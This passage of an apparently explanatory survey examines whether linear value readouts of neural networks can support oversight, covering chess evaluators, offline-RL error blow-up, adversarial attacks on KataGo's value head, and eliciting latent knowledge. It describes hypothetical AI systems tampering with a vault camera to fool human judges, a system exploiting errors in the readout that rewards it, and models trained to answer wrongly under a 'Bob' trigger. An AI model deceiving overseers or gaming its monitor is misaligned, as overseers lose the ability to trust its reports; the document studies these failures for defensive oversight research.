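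A readout can depend partly on activations that influence the network and partly on ones that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two in a readout that detects whether Gemma-2-9B is processing a true statement. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few active at a time. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the readout's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

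Removing features that ranked highly in both lists changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the readout changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Yet the features that mattered only to the readout had the largest effect on its score. A value readout with this problem could drop sharply while the model's behavior barely changed.

A poor readout score also doesn't prove that a layer is unimportant. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that copying some middle-layer activations from one image to another changed the count, even though readouts could recover little about the count from those activations.

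Jiang and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by steering along the value axis, but an intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. In the maze study, researchers copied activations from a maze with the agent or goal in a different place. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, but copying them at every layer always did. Someone who had tried only single layers might have concluded that the model ignores the maze.

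A readout that correctly identifies who is winning is useful to an overseer even if the network doesn't use that information. In that case, though, the readout can't show what the network will do next.

### Accurate values and bad moves

A readout can estimate value well and still be poor at choosing actions. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, had language models write short programs that measure features of a chess position, then combined these features to estimate White's chance of winning. They compared the estimates with Stockfish's on 1,000 positions. They also used each evaluator to choose moves, by picking the move that led to the position it rated best. These evaluators output the same kind of number as a readout, but they compute it from the programs' features rather than from a network's activations.

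| Evaluator | Correlation with Stockfish | Typical error | Chose Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features by GPT-4o mini | 0.806 | 0.156 | 17.2% |
| Features by GPT-5 mini | 0.789 | 0.160 | 33.5% |
| Neural network | 0.795 | 0.161 | 30.3% |
| Random moves | – | – | 11.4% |

The evaluator with the most accurate values chose the top move about half as often as the other two, and not much more often than random play.

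The two tests compare different positions. Positions from different games range from hopeless to winning, and an evaluator can achieve a high correlation by telling these apart. Choosing a good move depends on small differences, because the positions a player can reach in one move are mostly alike.

Suppose the two best moves lead to positions worth 0.62 and 0.58 to the player, and the evaluator's errors follow a normal curve with a typical size of 0.16. If c is the correlation between its errors on the two positions, the error in the difference has a typical size of 0.16 × √(2(1 − c)). The chance of ranking the moves correctly is therefore

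Φ(0.04 / (0.16 × √(2(1 − c))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the errors are unrelated, c is 0 and the chance is 57%. If c is 0.9, it is 71%, and if c is 0.99, it is 96%. The average error is the same in all three cases. An evaluator that overrates every position in a game by the same amount will still choose good moves, because the error cancels when it compares them.

An evaluator that only counts material can do well on values and badly on moves. The count predicts results fairly well, but most moves aren't captures, so nearly all of them leave it unchanged. One of GPT-4o mini's features just adds up the value of the pieces. GPT-5 mini also wrote more specific features, such as how close each side's pawns are to promotion, which can change with a single quiet move. This difference may explain the gap in the table, though Poesia and Sampaio don't test it.

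Counting how often an evaluator finds the top move also exaggerates the harm. If two moves are worth 0.62 and 0.61, choosing the second loses only 0.01. The average value lost per move would be a better measure.

*VinePPO* (2024) found the same failure in language models that solve maths problems. PPO's critic explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which normally indicates a good critic. *VinePPO* also sampled five possible next steps from the same partial answer and had the model finish each one 256 times to measure its true value. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of the five.

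Some next steps may have been too close in value to rank, since even an average of 256 completions can have a standard error of 0.03. But estimates from far fewer completions, nine by default, identified the best step much more reliably than the critic did, and training with those estimates also produced better models.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) links this result to the small margins between actions, and its method measures which margins are large enough to trust. An overseer could do the same for a readout by testing it on pairs of positions that are reached from the same state and have known values, then ignoring differences too small for the readout to rank reliably. A researcher can also include such pairs when fitting the readout, so that small differences between neighbouring positions count for more.

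Leela's value head nearly always rated the right move higher in the forgotten puzzles, partly because one move wins in a puzzle and the alternatives are usually far worse. Even a fairly inaccurate estimate can distinguish moves that differ so much. A readout that passes a test on puzzles may still be no help in a quiet position with several reasonable moves.

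## Value estimates under distribution shift

Suppose a researcher fits a value readout to recorded games between club players, and an overseer then uses it to judge a new chess program. The program will reach positions that club players rarely reach, and it will play on from a given position differently than they would. Either difference can make the readout wrong, even if it was accurate on held-out club games.

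Offline reinforcement learning is the closest formal model of this problem. It uses a fixed record of steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, to estimate how much reward a different policy would get. In the version that theorists have studied most, a researcher describes each state and action by a list of numbers called features and estimates the action value as a weighted sum of them. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) mentions that the features can come from a pretrained neural network, in which case they are frozen activations and the estimate is a linear readout.

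### Fitted Q-iteration

The standard method is fitted Q-iteration, which some papers call fitted Q-evaluation when the policy to be judged is fixed. It works as follows:

1. Start with any weights, such as zero.
2. For each recorded step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, compute the target r + γQ(s′,a′). Here Q is the current estimate and a′ is the action that the new policy would take in s′.
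3. Find the weights that minimise the squared difference between Q(s,a) and these targets.
4. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

This resembles the TD training of readouts with the later estimate held fixed, except that a′ need not be the recorded action. The method can therefore be used to evaluate a policy that nobody has tried.

Its weakness is that every target contains the previous round's errors. We can work out exactly what happens to these errors in an example with two states and one feature. The feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so a weight w gives the states values of w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero and the correct weight is w = 0. The discount is 0.9.

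Both states lead to the second, whose current estimate is 2w, so both have the target 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. If a fraction p of the data comes from the first state, the new weight w′ minimises

p(w′ − 1.8w)² + (1 − p)(2w′ − 1.8w)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w′ = w × 1.8(2 − p) / (4 − 3p)

| Share of data from the first state | Error multiplied each round by | Error after ten rounds, starting at 1 |
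|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | 357 |
| Half | 1.08 | 2.2 |
| One tenth | 0.92 | 0.46 |

When all the data come from the first state, raising its value to match its target also raises the value of the second state, which raises the target again. Data from the second state counteract this increase. The method converges only if less than a third of the data come from the first state.

Jiang and Xie (2025) trace this kind of failure to a theorem from 1996 in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. They stress that it can happen even with unlimited data, exact fitting and a single feature that represents the true value perfectly, as the feature in this example does. A researcher who checked only whether a good linear readout exists would miss the failure.

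The one-tenth mixture matches where the agent actually goes. An agent that starts in the first state spends one step there and all later steps in the second, and with a discount of 0.9, that first step carries a tenth of the total weight. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) generalizes this idea. It weights the recorded steps by where the new policy spends its time, so that each round shrinks the error, even when the estimate is not linear. The researcher then has to work out where the new policy would go, and weighting cannot make up for states that are missing from the record.

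### Exactly linear values are not enough

Wang, Foster and Kakade proved that no algorithm can solve the problem in general, even when the action values of every policy are exactly linear in d features and the data cover every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. Under these conditions, ordinary regression on a one-step task would find accurate weights from a modest number of examples, and the weights would work on any new case. But with H steps, for every algorithm there is some environment where it needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. For 20 features and ten steps, that is on the order of 10 billion samples.

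The proof constructs such an environment. With 20 features, each of the ten steps has ten ordinary states and one special state. The data cover the ordinary states evenly but never include a special one. The features of a special state are the sum of the features of the ten ordinary states, divided by √10. Values are linear in the features, so if each ordinary state is worth v, the special state is worth 10v/√10, or about 3.2v. One of the two actions in an ordinary state leads to the special state of the next step, so values grow by a factor of about 3.2 with every step back from the end.

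At the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of +1 or −1 at random. The special state at the start has a value of 0 if the two rewards are equally likely, and a value of 1 if the probability of +1 is 0.500005. The recorded data in the two cases differ only in this bias, which takes about 10 billion samples to detect.

The researchers designed this as a worst case, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. But it shows that covering all the directions in a network's activations does not guarantee covering the situations a new policy will reach.

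Policy completeness is a stronger condition that removes the problem. It requires that, when any weighted sum of the features is used to estimate the next states' values, the reward plus the expected estimate is also a weighted sum of the features. The readout can then match every target in fitted Q-iteration, so errors don't build up. With good coverage, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the horizon and the number of features.

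The two-state example fails this test. Guesses of w and 2w give a target of 1.8w in both states, but no non-zero multiple of the feature is equal in both. Adding a second feature that is 1 in both states would fix this, and with data from both states, the error would then shrink by a tenth each round.

Adding features can also do harm. Jiang and Xie point out that a richer set of value functions has more members that must meet the condition, so it can violate completeness more than a smaller set. Switching to a wider layer therefore may not fix the problem. Training a network to predict moves also gives no particular reason to expect its activations to be complete.

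*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Zanette, 2023) covers cases between completeness and the worst case. It measures incompleteness by a number β between 0 and 1, the largest fraction of the gap between an estimate and its target that the features fail to capture. The bound on the final error is 1/(1 − β) times what it would be under completeness, so a β of 0.7 makes it about 3.3 times as large. The bound applies to fitted Q-iteration only if the iteration converges. In the two-state example with equal data from both states, β is about 0.98 and fitted Q-iteration diverges.

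*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) relies on whole recorded episodes instead of separate steps. If action values are linear and the record includes, often enough, the states and actions that a new policy would visit, a manageable number of episodes is enough to evaluate that policy. Chess databases contain the complete games this requires, but they cover the necessary states and actions only for programs that play somewhat like the people in the database.

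### Pretrained features in practice

In *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021) tested whether these problems appear outside constructed examples. They used six standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a simulated robot walk. For each task they trained an agent in the usual way, then froze its value network and used the last hidden layer as features. These features should suit the task unusually well, because the network already used them to estimate the agent's value.

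They estimated the trained agent's value from a million recorded steps of its behavior, then added steps from an agent that acted at random to the original million. They used least-squares temporal difference learning, which solves directly for the weights that fitted Q-iteration would converge to. The table shows the typical error for two of the tasks.

| Task | Average true value | No random steps | 0.5 million | 1 million | 2 million |
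|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

Adding random steps generally made the estimates worse with fitted Q-iteration too, although more varied data usually helps in ordinary regression. The random steps force the weights to compromise between states the trained agent visits and states it would never reach, and this compromise then affects later targets.

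Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues also added a million steps from weaker agents, four for each task, and tested whether fitted Q-iteration could distinguish the trained agent from each weaker one. In 19 of the 24 cases, the typical error in the trained agent's value was larger than the average gap between the two agents. In nine cases, the error was above 1,000.

The conditions were favourable in other ways. At least 30% of every data set came from the agent under evaluation, and the researchers chose each method's best setting by checking its estimates against the true values, which an overseer could not do. Some of the extra error may be ordinary misfit, because the features may represent value less well in the states that random actions lead to. But in some cases the error grew exponentially from round to round, as the theory predicts. It also grew exponentially in a simulation with 100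 random features and 200 noiseless examples, where the values were exactly linear and ordinary regression on the true values would have recovered the weights perfectly.

### Fitting to final outcomes

A readout fitted to final outcomes avoids this kind of failure because its targets are recorded results, which don't change with the weights. In the two-state example, every recorded return is zero, so regression gives w = 0 at once with any mixture of data. Fitting to outcomes also doesn't require policy completeness.

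However, a readout fitted to game results can only estimate the value of the policy that produced the data. The club players trade queens 70% of the time and sacrifice the knight the other 30%, although they score only 0.50 when they trade and 0.80 when they sacrifice. A readout fitted to their results would value the position at 0.59, but a program that always sacrificed and otherwise played like them would score 0.80. Collecting more club games would only make the estimate of 0.59 more precise, because that is the correct value for the club players.

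A readout of action values, fitted to results after each move, would give the right value in this case because the program departs from the record at a single move. If the program also plays the rest of the game better, 0.80 is too low as well.

One can correct for a difference in policy by giving more weight to games that the new player would have been more likely to play. This is called importance sampling. The weight of a game is the product, over all of the player's moves, of

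(probability that the new policy makes the move) / (probability that the recorded policy makes it)

A behaviour predictor is useful here because it supplies the denominator of the ratio, which is the probability that the recorded players would choose a given move. The method gives the right answer on average, but the weights become extreme in long games because the ratios for all the moves are multiplied together. Suppose the recorded players chose evenly between two options at each of 20 moves, and the new policy always chooses the first. Only about one game in a million then matches the new policy, and all the others have a weight of zero. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Even if the ratio never exceeds 1.2, a 40-move game can have a weight of almost 1,500.

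The simplest solution is to let the new policy play and record what happens. Wang, Foster and Kakade note that regression on these results needs only a modest number of samples, even under the assumptions of their theorem. Collecting the results is easy in chess but harder when a trial could do damage or when nobody can tell whether the result was good. An overseer most needs a readout in those harder cases.

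### Pessimism and staying close to the record

If no new data are available, a learner can still avoid relying on estimates based on little data. Suppose one move scored 0.60 in 1,000 recorded games, and another scored 0.875 in four. Two standard errors are at most 0.03 for the first move and 0.5 for the second. A pessimistic learner compares the low ends of these ranges, 0.57 and 0.375, and chooses the first move. If the ranges contain the true values, the chosen move is worse than any alternative by at most the difference between that alternative's true value and its low estimate. The record therefore needs to cover one good policy well, even if it covers bad policies poorly.

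For whole policies, Jiang and Xie describe a method that retains every value function that fits the recorded data and scores a policy by the lowest of their estimates. An overseer could crudely approximate this by fitting several readouts that perform about equally well on recorded games and using the lowest score.

Another method subtracts a penalty from each estimate. For linear estimates from n examples, the penalty is proportional to

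√(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ / n)

where φ is the list of features of the new case and Σ records how strongly the data vary in each direction. If the average squared feature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a new case in the second direction gets ten times the penalty of one of the same size in the first. This is cheap to compute for a readout, and it would flag activations unlike those in the fitting data.

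But the penalty is reliable only under a condition even stronger than policy completeness. In the hard environment with the special states, the formula penalizes the unrecorded special states exactly as much as the recorded ordinary ones, because the special states' features point in directions that the data cover well. With deep networks, a common shortcut is to apply the formula to the last layer, but Jiang and Xie warn that this loses the theoretical guarantee.

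Many practical methods instead keep the new policy near the recorded behaviour by penalising the logarithm of the ratio between their action probabilities. This helps, but small differences at each step can still multiply over a long task. The logarithm also makes the restraint weak, since a move that the new policy makes 1,000 times as often as the recorded players adds only 6.9 to the penalty for that move. A tighter restraint would keep the readout more accurate but stop the new policy from becoming much better than the recorded players.

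Pessimistic value estimates are useful for a learner choosing actions but less useful for a warning system, because a low score could mean either that things are going badly or that the situation is unfamiliar. An overseer would do better to see the estimate and its uncertainty separately.

### Models trained on records with returns

Another approach is to include returns in a behaviour predictor's training data. *Decision Transformer* (2021) trained a network on sequences in which each state and action comes with the total reward the agent went on to collect. To use the network, one specifies a high return, and it predicts the actions that would follow.

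A perfect predictor of this kind obeys Bayes' rule:

P(a | s, win) = P(a | s) × P(win | s, a) / P(win | s)

In the club players' position, the trade wins 40% of the time and the sacrifice 75%. The overall chance of a win is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.505. With a win as the requested return, the model would choose the trade with probability 0.7 × 0.40 / 0.505, or 55%. That is less than the original 70%, but the model would still choose the worse move more often than the better one.

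Asking a model for a high return can also make it favour luck over good decisions. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. If the requested return is 1, the model will always choose the second action, although it returns only 0.1 on average.

The same formula gives an implicit estimate of relative value. Requesting a win multiplies the probability of the trade by 0.55/0.70, or 0.79, so a win is 0.79 times as likely after the trade as in the position overall. This ratio doesn't give the overall probability of a win.

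*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) trains a network to predict the return before it predicts the action, using recorded play of 41 Atari games by agents ranging from beginners to experts. At test time, the researchers shifted the predicted returns upwards before the network chose an action. The return output is a value head, so an overseer could read it without fitting a separate readout. But it estimates what the recorded agents would earn from that point in the game. For a new agent that plays in a way the recordings don't contain, it would have to extrapolate, just as a readout fitted to outcomes would.

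### Lost positions that Go programs rate as won

A value head can give wrong estimates on inputs unlike its training data, even in a superhuman system. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's value head had learned to predict the results of games that KataGo played against itself. In the games KataGo lost to the strongest of these programs, the value head typically estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the opponent captured the large group of stones that decided the game.

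An estimate of 99% or more in a game that ends in defeat has an error of at least 4.6, measured as −log of the probability given to the actual result, compared with 0.69 for a guess of 50%. KataGo's predictions came close to their usual accuracy only in the last 40 to 50 moves. The opponent's value estimate changed much more gradually and was less confident, so such positions are not inherently impossible to judge. But the opponent had trained on these games, and it played so badly in general that human amateurs could beat it.

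KataGo's value head predicted the outcome of self-play, but the actual game continued against a different player. The 99% estimate may have been nearly right for self-play from these positions, since a copy of KataGo playing the other side might also have missed the winning plan.

These errors would be hard for a monitor to catch. Comparing the estimate for a position with the estimates for the positions after it can expose an inconsistent value head, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles. But KataGo's estimates were mostly consistent from move to move even though they were wrong, so the TD error stayed small until the collapse, when a warning was usually too late. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss, which would have given an overseer some notice. Searching more continuations helped KataGo judge the decisive positions, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when searching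 10 million positions per move.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from the kind of positions that had caused it trouble. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version that did little search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the repaired networks. Using a variation on the old weakness, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version with enough search to be superhuman. This extra training took more computing power for each gain in win rate than the original training had, so the repair had made KataGo harder to beat. Training KataGo much more on such positions might make beating it impractical.

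*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tried broader repairs, including repeated rounds of such training and a different network design. Newly trained opponents still beat every repaired program. Adding known failures to the training data had corrected the value estimates for those positions, but the estimates remained unreliable for similar positions that a determined opponent could find. A system rewarded according to a readout might find similar errors in the readout.

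## Whose value a readout reports

A value readout can be accurate and still answer a different question from the one the overseer had in mind. Take a network that predicts people's chess moves. For a single position, its activations could contain any of four estimates of how well White is doing:

- what the player with the white pieces believes her prospects are
- her actual prospects, given how well she and her opponent play
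- the value of the position under best play
- what a human judge would say about it

Suppose White is a bishop down but can force checkmate by sacrificing her queen. (The numbers here are invented.) Under best play, the position is worth 1 to White. If one novice in ten finds the sacrifice and the other nine average 0.45, White's expected score in a game between novices is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505. If nine experts in ten find it and the tenth also averages 0.45, her expected score in a game between experts is 0.945. A novice playing White may notice only the missing bishop and put her chances at 0.30. A judge who sees that Black's king is exposed but misses the checkmate may say 0.65.

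| Quantity | Value | Labels that would teach it to a readout |
|---|---|---|
| The novice's belief | 0.30 | Players' own estimates during the game |
| Actual prospects, novices | 0.505 | Results of games between novices |
| Actual prospects, experts | 0.945 | Results of games between experts |
| Best play | 1 | Evaluations by a strong engine |
| The judge's opinion | 0.65 | The judge's ratings |

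The labels determine which of these a readout learns. If a researcher pools equal numbers of novice and expert games, and the activations don't reveal how strong the players are, the readout will output the average of the two groups' values, 0.725, which is wrong for both groups.

When White is a queen up and Black has no threats, all these quantities are close to 1. As with other correlates of value, the researcher can tell them apart only in positions where they differ, such as the one with the queen sacrifice.

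### Predicting players of different strengths

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) presents a network that receives a position and both players' ratings, and predicts the move that a person with the first rating would play against someone with the second. It learned from 169 million games on the website Lichess and predicts about 53% of human moves correctly. Its value head learned from the results of these games, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so it estimates the players' actual prospects at the given ratings. In the example, it should output about 0.01 for two novices and 0.89 for two experts.

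A network trained only on moves would have less need to compute actual prospects, since moves mainly reflect what players believe. Maia-2's predicted move changed in up to 22% of positions when Tang and colleagues changed the rating of the player to move, but in at most 6% when they changed the opponent's rating. Yet the opponent's strength strongly affects the result. A player rated 200 points above the opponent wins roughly 75% of the time.

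Tang and colleagues also fitted linear readouts for Stockfish's overall evaluation of middle-game positions, using activations from just before and just after the ratings enter the computation. The later readouts were less accurate, especially at low ratings, and Tang and colleagues suggest that the network is adjusting for human imperfections. Ratings had no such effect on readouts of simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops. An overseer might therefore do better to use the earlier activations to read the value under best play, but needs the later ones to read a novice's actual prospects.

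Best-play values can also lead to bad decisions when imperfect players have to finish the game. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired an earlier Maia network, rated 1900, with a Leela network of similar strength. When the two preferred different moves, a manager chose between them. Against a weak version of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35.

With a stronger version of Stockfish as the manager, the team scored 0.48, and letting the manager search more deeply raised this only to 0.50. The same manager would have scored 0.94 if it had played the games itself. A manager that learned from the team's own results scored 0.54, although it saw only the position, not the two moves on offer. Shoresh and Loewenstein argue that the engine did worse because it values each move as if it would play the rest of the game, and so doesn't allow for its teammates'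 later mistakes.

Another manager played out both moves, with the better teammate continuing against the actual opponent, and chose the move with the better result. It scored 0.80, partly because it knew exactly how the opponent would reply. The trained manager's lead over the engine also depended on the team. When Leela was somewhat stronger than Maia, the engine was the better manager, and in more unequal teams neither manager improved on Leela alone.

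### Knowledge behind weak play

A network that imitates a weak player may contain information that the player lacks. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in Maia-2. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but plays the best move at some higher setting and at every setting above it. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced winning chances by more than 10 percentage points.

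They first tested whether the network still represents important features of the position when it imitates weak players. They defined 172 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a knight is attacking two valuable pieces, whether a rook is pinned to its king, or whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. They fitted a linear readout for each concept at each of Maia-2's 11 rating settings. The readouts averaged about 96% accuracy at every setting, where guessing would give 50%. Readouts fitted at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest.

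These concepts are facts about the current board, which the network receives as input, so high accuracy alone is not surprising. Accuracy hardly changed between settings even though move quality changed a great deal, and this result is more informative.

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the activations at low rating settings contain enough information to choose better moves. They froze the network except for its output layer, which turns the final 1,024 activations into a score for each move. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they trained a new output layer to choose the best move at every rating setting. In a separate experiment, they kept the original output layer and steered the network by amplifying internal features associated with each concept. The table shows how often the network chose the best move in new positions.

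| Rating setting | Original network | With steering | With new output layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised accuracy at the lowest settings only to 16.3%.

An output layer can only reweight the activations it receives, so the large improvement suggests that the information needed to find the better move was already in the activations when the network blundered. When Jiao and colleagues trained the new layers only on activations from the highest setting, accuracy at the lowest settings still reached 80.0%. The layers must therefore have relied on information that is stored in much the same way at high and low settings.

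Jiao and colleagues selected positions that Maia-2 gets right at its highest setting and used those moves as the training targets. The experiment could therefore show that the low settings retain the information the highest setting uses, but not that Maia-2 contains information beyond what that setting uses. The highest setting covers everyone rated 2000 or above, so it falls well short of best play. A test for further information would train the output layer on positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every setting, then check whether it improves on new ones.

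Training a separate layer for each concept also makes the task easier. Most of the 172 concepts concern a particular square, for example whether an opposing piece on e4 is underdefended. The layer for that concept trains only on positions where the best move deals with e4, usually by capturing there, so it could improve a lot just by favouring captures on e4. This would explain why layers trained for one concept usually did worse than the original network on positions chosen for other concepts.

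Jiao and colleagues did not include who is winning among their concepts, and they left out anything that requires planning several moves ahead. Tang and colleagues' readouts of Stockfish's evaluation became less accurate at low ratings, so value may be less stable across settings than threats and pins are.

The rating setting can also change which layers contribute most to a move's score. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of the 128 attention heads in Maia-3, a later network with eight layers, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed each time. The average of the heads' layer numbers, weighted by these changes, measures how deep in the network the relevant computation takes place.

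The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500, with the same weights, moved the average 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks and 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper for forks by other pieces. For knight forks, two heads in later layers contributed four to eight times as much, while an important early head's contribution stayed roughly constant. Blunders also shifted 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, even though they became less likely, so growing confidence in a good move can't fully explain the shift. Litman measured scores for moves rather than value, but the result suggests that researchers who choose the best layer for a readout at one rating should check that choice at others.

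### Eliciting latent knowledge

In many tasks outside games, there is no final score or strong engine, so people have to provide the labels. A readout may then learn the fourth quantity, the judge's opinion. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, people judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the network probably has to represent what really happened, but the people judging the video see only a diamond.

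Christiano and colleagues propose adding a reporter, a second output that uses the network's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" A value readout is a simple reporter that answers "How well is this going?" People would train the reporter on cases they understand and hope that it also answers truthfully in cases they don't. It could learn to be a direct translator, which converts what the network represents into an answer, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video.

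A readout that reports the truth and one that predicts human opinion (a human simulator) give identical answers on cases that people judge correctly. If people make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. Suppose a chess judge labels 1,000 positions and gets 20 wrong because she overrates attacks on the king. The truthful readout differs from 20 of her labels, while the human simulator matches them all. Correcting the 20 labels removes the truthful readout's disadvantage but doesn't give it an advantage.

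Better labels solve only part of the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider a proposal in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the video with what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts could get them right and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach the labellers more, but the same problem remains wherever the network has learned something that the labellers haven't. The network might also have no concept that corresponds to "diamond", in which case it is unclear how to translate its representation.

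Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they can describe any plausible way for it to fail. They don't argue that failure is likely, and they find it plausible that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the network already represents.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the argument in theorems about systems that always earn the highest available score. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such system ends up predicting the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, training may still produce a system that predicts the evaluator. The second theorem doesn't establish how probable this is, and it assumes that training doesn't favor one system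 over another when they score equally well.

A linear readout can only report values that can be computed as a weighted sum of a layer's activations. If the truth is available in that form and the judge's opinion isn't, the readout can't learn to predict the judge. But representing people's opinions helps a model predict human writing, so the judge's opinion may be available too. When Farquhar and colleagues mentioned a character's view of a film in the prompt, unsupervised readouts predicted that view instead of the review's sentiment.

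The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to train a reporter that doesn't help predict what the human will believe. In one version, a second network predicts the human's behaviour from the reporter's activations, and the reporter is penalised if they help. But people are usually right about easy cases, so a truthful reporter's activations would also help predict what they believe. The penalty would have to target the cases where truth and opinion differ, which are the hardest to label.

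### Models trained to give wrong answers

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether readouts can recover the truth when a model's output is wrong. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In one task, the models judged whether a sum was correct, and with Bob in the prompt they learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high. The experiment covered eight models and 12 sets of questions.

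Mallen and colleagues then fitted linear readouts on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The model outputs the correct answer on Alice's questions, so a readout could have learned to report either the correct answer or the model's output. Readouts from the middle layers mostly still reported the correct answer when the model gave Bob's wrong one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between the untruthful and truthful contexts. When they fitted it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. Its AUC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 for a readout trained to match Bob and a ceiling of 0.87 for one trained on correct labels.

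In later layers, readouts sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a readout works nearly as well as in the best layer on the kind of questions used to fit it. Burns and colleagues' search for consistent answers rarely followed the output, but it was less accurate. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when fitted on everything, although its main advantage is supposed to be that it works without labels on hard questions.

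The readouts could also flag unusual cases without identifying the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of readouts across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case departed from it. This measure separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUC of up to 0.95, although the fitting data included none of Bob's questions.

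These results are encouraging, but the task was easier than the one Christiano and colleagues describe. The readouts were fitted to correct labels, and the same training that taught the models the wrong answers also trained them to give the correct ones. A closer test would fit readouts to labels from a judge who makes systematic mistakes, using a model whose training favours representing both the truth and the judge's opinion.

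*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that deliberately trains a model with evaluators of varying quality, giving it information about how good the oversight is in each case. Users then ask the trained model for the answer that an ideal evaluator would want.

Researchers could use Maia-3's rating setting to study this kind of extrapolation in chess. The network represents a rating as a mixture of a "weak" vector and a "strong" one, so a researcher could enter a rating higher than any person has. They could then use an engine to check whether the network gets closer to best play or just exaggerates the habits of strong humans. It would be much harder to check whether a language model has extrapolated correctly to an ideal judge.

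### From what people want to what is good

Even an accurate readout of how well things are going for the person a network predicts may be a bad target for another system. If the text is a con artist's correspondence, the reading should rise when the victim sends money. A model's own value estimate is no better as a measure of what is good. Jiang and colleagues' value axis, for example, mainly tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing. To judge whether an outcome is desirable, an overseer would need to find something else in the network, such as a general concept of human values.

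In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) argues that a model may well contain a concept of human values in a simple form. Neural networks often represent complicated things simply. For example, some image networks have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees. By contrast, a perfect simulation of every molecule in a group of people would in some sense contain their values, but nobody would know where to look for them.

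Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises the features of an object that affect things far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to someone looking from across a field. A network that can't track every detail needs such summaries to make predictions. Human values might be part of a similar summary of people, and Wentworth thinks there is about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction represent them simply.

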